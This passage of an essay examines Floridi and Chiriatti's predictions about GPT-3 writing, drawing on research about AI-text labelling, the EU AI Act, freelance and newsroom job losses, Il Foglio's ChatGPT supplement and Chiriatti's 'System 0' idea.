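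Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether tailoring helps to change people's minds, so their result leaves open whether it contributes to filter bubbles. A filter bubble only requires text that pleases supporters, and text can do that very well even if it is poor at converting opponents.

Chatbots could do this on a large scale, but few people rely on them for news so far. Weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide, according to *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, The Decoder's article on the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. The article describes a risk that chatbots will reinforce users' beliefs and a chance that they will show people a wider range of views.

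Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), also in *Science*, directly measured how the order in which people see posts affects polarisation. They reordered the feeds of volunteers on the social network X for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Seeing fewer hostile partisan posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them cooler by a similar amount. The effect was small but came quickly. Because the researchers only reordered posts, the study shows that selecting posts can affect polarisation but leaves open whether machine-written text adds to the effect.

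### Leaving the repairs visible

Floridi and Chiriatti expected texts to carry marks, like the visible repairs on a restored vase. They also expected new rules on responsibility for texts, much as copyright law developed once people could copy works easily.

Labeling propaganda as AI-generated probably won't stop it from persuading people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. Few people had firm views on these policies, and the messages relied on evidence, so a label might matter more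 for an emotional appeal or a personal story. Some older experiments did find that labels made people view messages less favorably, including one described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), in which people disliked GPT-3's vaccine messages once they carried an AI label.

Publishers who honestly label AI-generated content can lose clicks and readers' trust. Fully AI-generated banner adverts got 19% more clicks than human-made ones in a field study, but disclosure cut clicks by 31%, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If both figures applied to the same advert, a labelled AI version would get about 82 clicks for every 100 on a human-made version. In news, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust and willingness to subscribe, while one-line labels did not.

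A one-line label doesn't show which parts of an article came from AI, however. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 34 news readers suggested alternatives. Some wanted details they could open if interested, or a graphic showing how much of an article came from AI, which is close to the restored vase. Others wanted explicit "no AI" labels, a serious version of the joke warning at the end of Floridi and Chiriatti's commentary.

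Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure when someone uses AI to generate or alter a text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this duty. It also gave companies more time to meet a separate requirement to add machine-readable marks to the output of AI systems that were already on the market.

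Publishers in the EU do not have to disclose anything if a text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The law therefore does more for Floridi and Chiriatti's second wish, clear responsibility, than for their first.

Much of what worried Chiriatti and Floridi falls outside the labelling duty. Advertising copy and cheap novels don't usually inform the public on matters of public interest. AI news sites often do. Those that meet the criteria for NewsGuard's running list, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, are unlikely to qualify for the exception, because the list includes only sites that publish without significant human oversight. But an owner can claim to employ an editor, and regulators first have to find the owner. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 listed sites to Storm-1516,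 a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers and has no reason to label its articles.

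## Writers and journalists: from composing to prompting and selecting

The European Union's exception for human review gives publishers a reason to keep an editor who checks a language model's text before publication. Floridi and Chiriatti expected writers themselves to take on a similar role.

Floridi and Chiriatti predict that writers will have less work, at least of the kind that writing has always involved. Those whose jobs still consist in writing will need to be good at "prompt & collate", which replaces "cut & paste". They will have to shape the prompts and combine the results "intelligently", so the new jobs will still take a lot of human brain power. Floridi and Chiriatti do not mention checking whether the text is true, which has since become a large part of the work.

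### Eight essays, one article

Their example is an opinion piece that the *Guardian* published in 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" According to the newspaper's note, GPT-3 wrote eight essays, each with a different argument. The editors combined the best parts of each, though they could have printed one whole. They also cut lines and paragraphs and changed the order in places. They said this took less time than editing many human opinion pieces. Floridi and Chiriatti complained that nobody could tell how heavily the piece had been edited, and they tended to agree with critics who called it misleading.

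Choosing from eight essays can make up for an unreliable model. If each essay independently has a one-in-four chance of being good enough to print, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. A model that produces a printable essay nine times out of ten needs only one attempt to match that. Collating therefore helps most when the model is mediocre, and Floridi and Chiriatti expected the models to improve.

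Editors collated the *Guardian* article as part of their existing jobs, so the example is stronger evidence that writers will have less work than that they will have new work.

Floridi and Chiriatti's example of job losses has a similar problem. Microsoft was replacing dozens of MSN journalists, but MSN mostly carried articles from other publishers, so much of the journalists' work was choosing and presenting stories. Software was already taking over selection before most people had heard of GPT-3.

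### Employees and freelancers

The best evidence on employees comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (first titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*), Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including journalism and marketing, to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes in earnings between people who took up chatbots and similar people who did not. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

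Some people's work did change. According to the 2026 summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 42% of the new tasks that workers attributed to AI involved generating content, 35% involved reviewing AI output or making sure it followed the rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into how the workplace runs. These tasks are close to prompting and collating, with checking added. But even in workplaces that supported AI, only about one in five users had taken on any such task, and most used the chatbot for their existing work.

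The Danish comparison can miss losses that fall on everyone in an occupation, whether or not they use AI, such as when readers leave a newspaper for chatbots. The Danish records also end in December 2024. In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). That figure covers many jobs besides writing and doesn't by itself show that AI caused the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the fall in early-career jobs in Denmark did not come from firms that adopted AI.

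Freelance writers lost work much faster. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied job postings on a large freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to postings for work that depends more on manual skills, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Postings for writing fell most, by about 30%, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

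In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou report smaller losses among freelancers on the platform Upwork. People who sold copyediting, proofreading and similar services got about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less. Their data covered only the first six to eight months, and the losses were still growing. Freelancers with the best records lost more than others in the same occupation.

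The decline in writing jobs has continued. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), Chin, Kala and colleagues at OpenAI and Upwork found that content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Over the next year, content writing's share of postings fell from 1.84% to 1.27%, a drop of almost a third. Content writing made up over 14% of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled.

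Many clients seem to be doing the prompting themselves. Chin and colleagues also looked at postings that asked for AI skills or tools, where freelancers who are good at prompting should do well. Even among these postings, the share for AI-written content fell between 2023 and 2025, while the shares for video production and social-media campaigns rose.

The losses on Upwork are compatible with the Danish results. Suppose a company employs a marketing assistant and also buys ten product descriptions a month from a freelancer. Once the assistant can draft all ten with ChatGPT, the freelancer loses the order, and the assistant's pay and hours stay the same. Unlike a freelancer paid for each text, an employee is paid for a mixture of tasks, and 85% of the Danish users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Freelance contracts are also short, so a client can stop buying within weeks.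 Floridi and Chiriatti's first claim therefore holds best for people who sell text by the piece.

### In the newsroom

It is hard to tell whether journalists have widely adopted the *Guardian*'s method. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's AI detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector, whose maker employs some of the researchers, flagged 9.1% of the articles, about 5% as fully AI-generated and 4% as a mixture of human and AI text.

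The rate of AI use was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. The rate was highest for weather reports, which fits Floridi and Chiriatti's remark that newspapers were already automating formulaic texts in 2020.

At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Much of the AI text in the opinion pages came from guests whose main job isn't writing, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Veteran columnists used almost none.

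A detector can't show how much collating the editors did. When editors cut up and rearrange eight AI essays, a machine has still written nearly every sentence, so Pangram would probably label the result fully AI-generated, as it would a single essay that somebody pasted in without reading.

Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that the detector flagged as fully AI-generated and 100 that it judged human. They found at least one fabricated or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI articles and in 5 of the others. The errors included invented quotations and wrong dates. Better models may make fewer mistakes today, but in 2025 many newspapers were printing AI text that nobody had checked properly. Only 7 of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers disclosed the use of AI.

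The Italian daily *Il Foglio* was much more open about using AI. For a month from March 2025, it published a four-page daily supplement that ChatGPT wrote. Its journalists asked the questions and supervised the answers, according to Il Foglio's *A first assessment of Foglio AI* (2025). The editor, Claudio Cerasa, typed the instructions each morning. He dropped articles with many errors but printed those with a few, to show readers what mistakes AI makes, according to CJR's *The Experiment* (2025).

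CJR reports that Cerasa never refined the results, but in Il Foglio's *A one-month experiment* (2025), a published conversation between the newspaper and ChatGPT, Cerasa says he usually asks for two or three drafts. Both can be true if he asked for new drafts but did not rewrite them by hand. Poynter (2025) complained at the time that the newspaper was vague about how it made the supplement.

Cerasa did a lot of prompting, some selecting and apparently little combining. According to Il Foglio, the hardest part was learning how to question the model. Long prompts produced good editorials, but the model did worse with too much freedom. Its imitations of particular writers were so-so, and when Cerasa gave it links to articles to rewrite, it copied too much.

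Cerasa described the new skill as "asking the right questions" and expected AI to create jobs for people who have it, according to The News International's *Italian newspaper gives free rein to AI, admires its irony*. He compared a good prompt to clear guidance for a writer on style, tone, aim and editorial line. Editors have always given that guidance, so prompting is also an editor's skill, and a newspaper needs fewer editors than writers.

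Cerasa missed having someone argue with him. A journalist given an assignment may come back with notes and say that the idea is wrong, but ChatGPT did not. He also thought that AI would never break a story, find direct sources or report from the field. Floridi and Chiriatti's prediction is about writing, which is only part of a reporter's job, and a newspaper that generates its prose with AI still has to find out what happened.

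The supplement's commercial success is hard to judge. Cerasa told CJR that newsstand sales rose by 60% on the first day, but people were buying a novelty that had made news around the world, so another newspaper could not count on the same response.

### Who does the collating?

In an early experiment in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that AI improved both productivity and quality in professional writing, as Chin and colleagues note. It also helped weaker workers more than stronger ones, which gives clients less reason to pay extra for a good writer.

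Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this effect in 2.26 million Upwork contracts. They used the profiles of 49,610 freelancers to predict how much work each would get, and measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of skills, experience and reputation fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed kinds of work, compared with work that AI could not do. The contribution of price rose by about 1.1%, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers.

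These figures cover many kinds of work besides writing, but they are awkward for Floridi and Chiriatti. If prompting and collating take a lot of brain power, clients should care more about skill than they appear to. Perhaps clients underrate the skill because they see only the finished text.

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and described a shift from producing work to checking AI output and fitting it into the task. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that freelancers are making this shift on unfavorable terms. A client generates a draft, notices that it sounds machine-written, and hires someone to repair it for less than an original text used to cost. Translators went through this earlier. Correcting a machine translation pays less than translating from scratch, although a fluent mistake can be harder to catch than an obvious one. A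 writer who spends the day repairing drafts also gets less practice at writing, and so may gradually lose the skill needed to repair them well.

Rajpal's position paper draws partly on unpublished interviews, so it doesn't show how common such jobs are. Its most worrying argument is that as AI agents learn to carry out whole tasks, they will take over the checking too.

The hardest objection to the prediction about collating is that a model can now do the collating too. In one prompt, a user can ask it to write eight essays, compare them, combine the best parts, check the facts against sources and cut the result to length. That covers everything the *Guardian*'s editors said they did. Floridi and Chiriatti can say little in reply without contradicting their own theory. They believe a machine can write a good essay without intelligence, so it is hard to see why it would need intelligence to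 choose between essays.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as the best essay. One newspaper may want an essay that suits its politics, and another may want one that provokes readers to write letters. But an editor can state such a preference in a few sentences and apply it to hundreds of articles. Responsibility is harder to hand over, because a newspaper that prints a libel can't pass the blame to a model. The newspaper therefore has a good reason to keep an editor, though not necessarily many writers.

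### What the two authors said later

By 2023 Floridi had added checking to the skills of prompting and selecting. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he asked ChatGPT to summarize the *Divine Comedy* in 50 words. The summary was too long and called the work an epic poem, which Floridi disputes, but it was better than a mediocre student's. He concluded that teachers should show students how to choose the right prompts, check the result and know what to correct. He wrote that people really know a topic when they can correct and improve a Wikipedia entry about it and decide whether anyone should write the entry.

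This extends the 2020 claim and makes the skill more demanding. Someone who knows nothing about Dante can combine three summaries of the *Divine Comedy* into one that reads well, but can't tell which of the three is wrong.

Floridi also became less sure that people would keep the job. In the 2023 editorial, he says that some jobs will disappear while others emerge, and he lists our "replaceability" as "synthesisers and evaluators of content" among the open questions. Collating is mostly synthesising and evaluating, so Floridi had seen the objection within three years, though he does not answer it in the editorial.

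Floridi's next proposal gave the person who prompts a larger role. *Distant Writing* (Floridi, 2025) describes authors as designers who use language models to generate stories and keep creative control through precise prompts and repeated refinement. The name plays on "distant reading", Franco Moretti's term for studying large numbers of books by computer. Petrassi (2025), in *Literature in the era of distant writing*, interprets this as a move from producing text to designing the constraints on a narrative. Floridi has tried distant writing himself, and discussed writing an entire book with AI in the podcast *How do you write an entire book with AI* (2025).

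Distant writing extends prompting and collating to literature, where it works better than in news because a novelist can keep any sentence that suits the design. Reporters also need their sentences to be true, and refining the prompt can't replace interviewing witnesses.

Chiriatti's later work is more of a revision. *Artificial unconsciousness* starts from psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and logical. Chiriatti adds System 0, meaning any software that stands between people and reality and presents them with a particular version of it. System 0 acts before a person begins to think. Chiriatti argues that people make real choices only if they have real options, so a machine that has already narrowed the options leaves them with less of a choice than they suppose.

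He does not apply this to the *Guardian* article, but it applies there too. The editors could choose freely among eight essays, but GPT-3 wrote all eight. They could not choose an argument that GPT-3 never produced, and a person who starts from finished drafts may never think of it. In 2020 Chiriatti and Floridi treated the collator's intelligence as the safeguard. If Chiriatti is right about System 0, the program influences that intelligence before the collator makes any decisions.

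Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) develop the idea in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, which describes a layer that shapes what reaches both of Kahneman's systems. In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) defend it against rival theories, including one in which AI is a "System 3" that can take over from a person's own thinking. Both papers' arguments are theoretical. However, the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger says in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind?* that people have feared for critical thinking at every technological advance, and "it hasn't quite happened".

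An experiment could test how far the worry applies to writers. One group would outline an article before reading eight AI drafts, and another would read the drafts first. Researchers would then count the arguments in the finished articles that appear in none of the drafts. If Chiriatti is right, the group that read the drafts first should produce fewer of these arguments.
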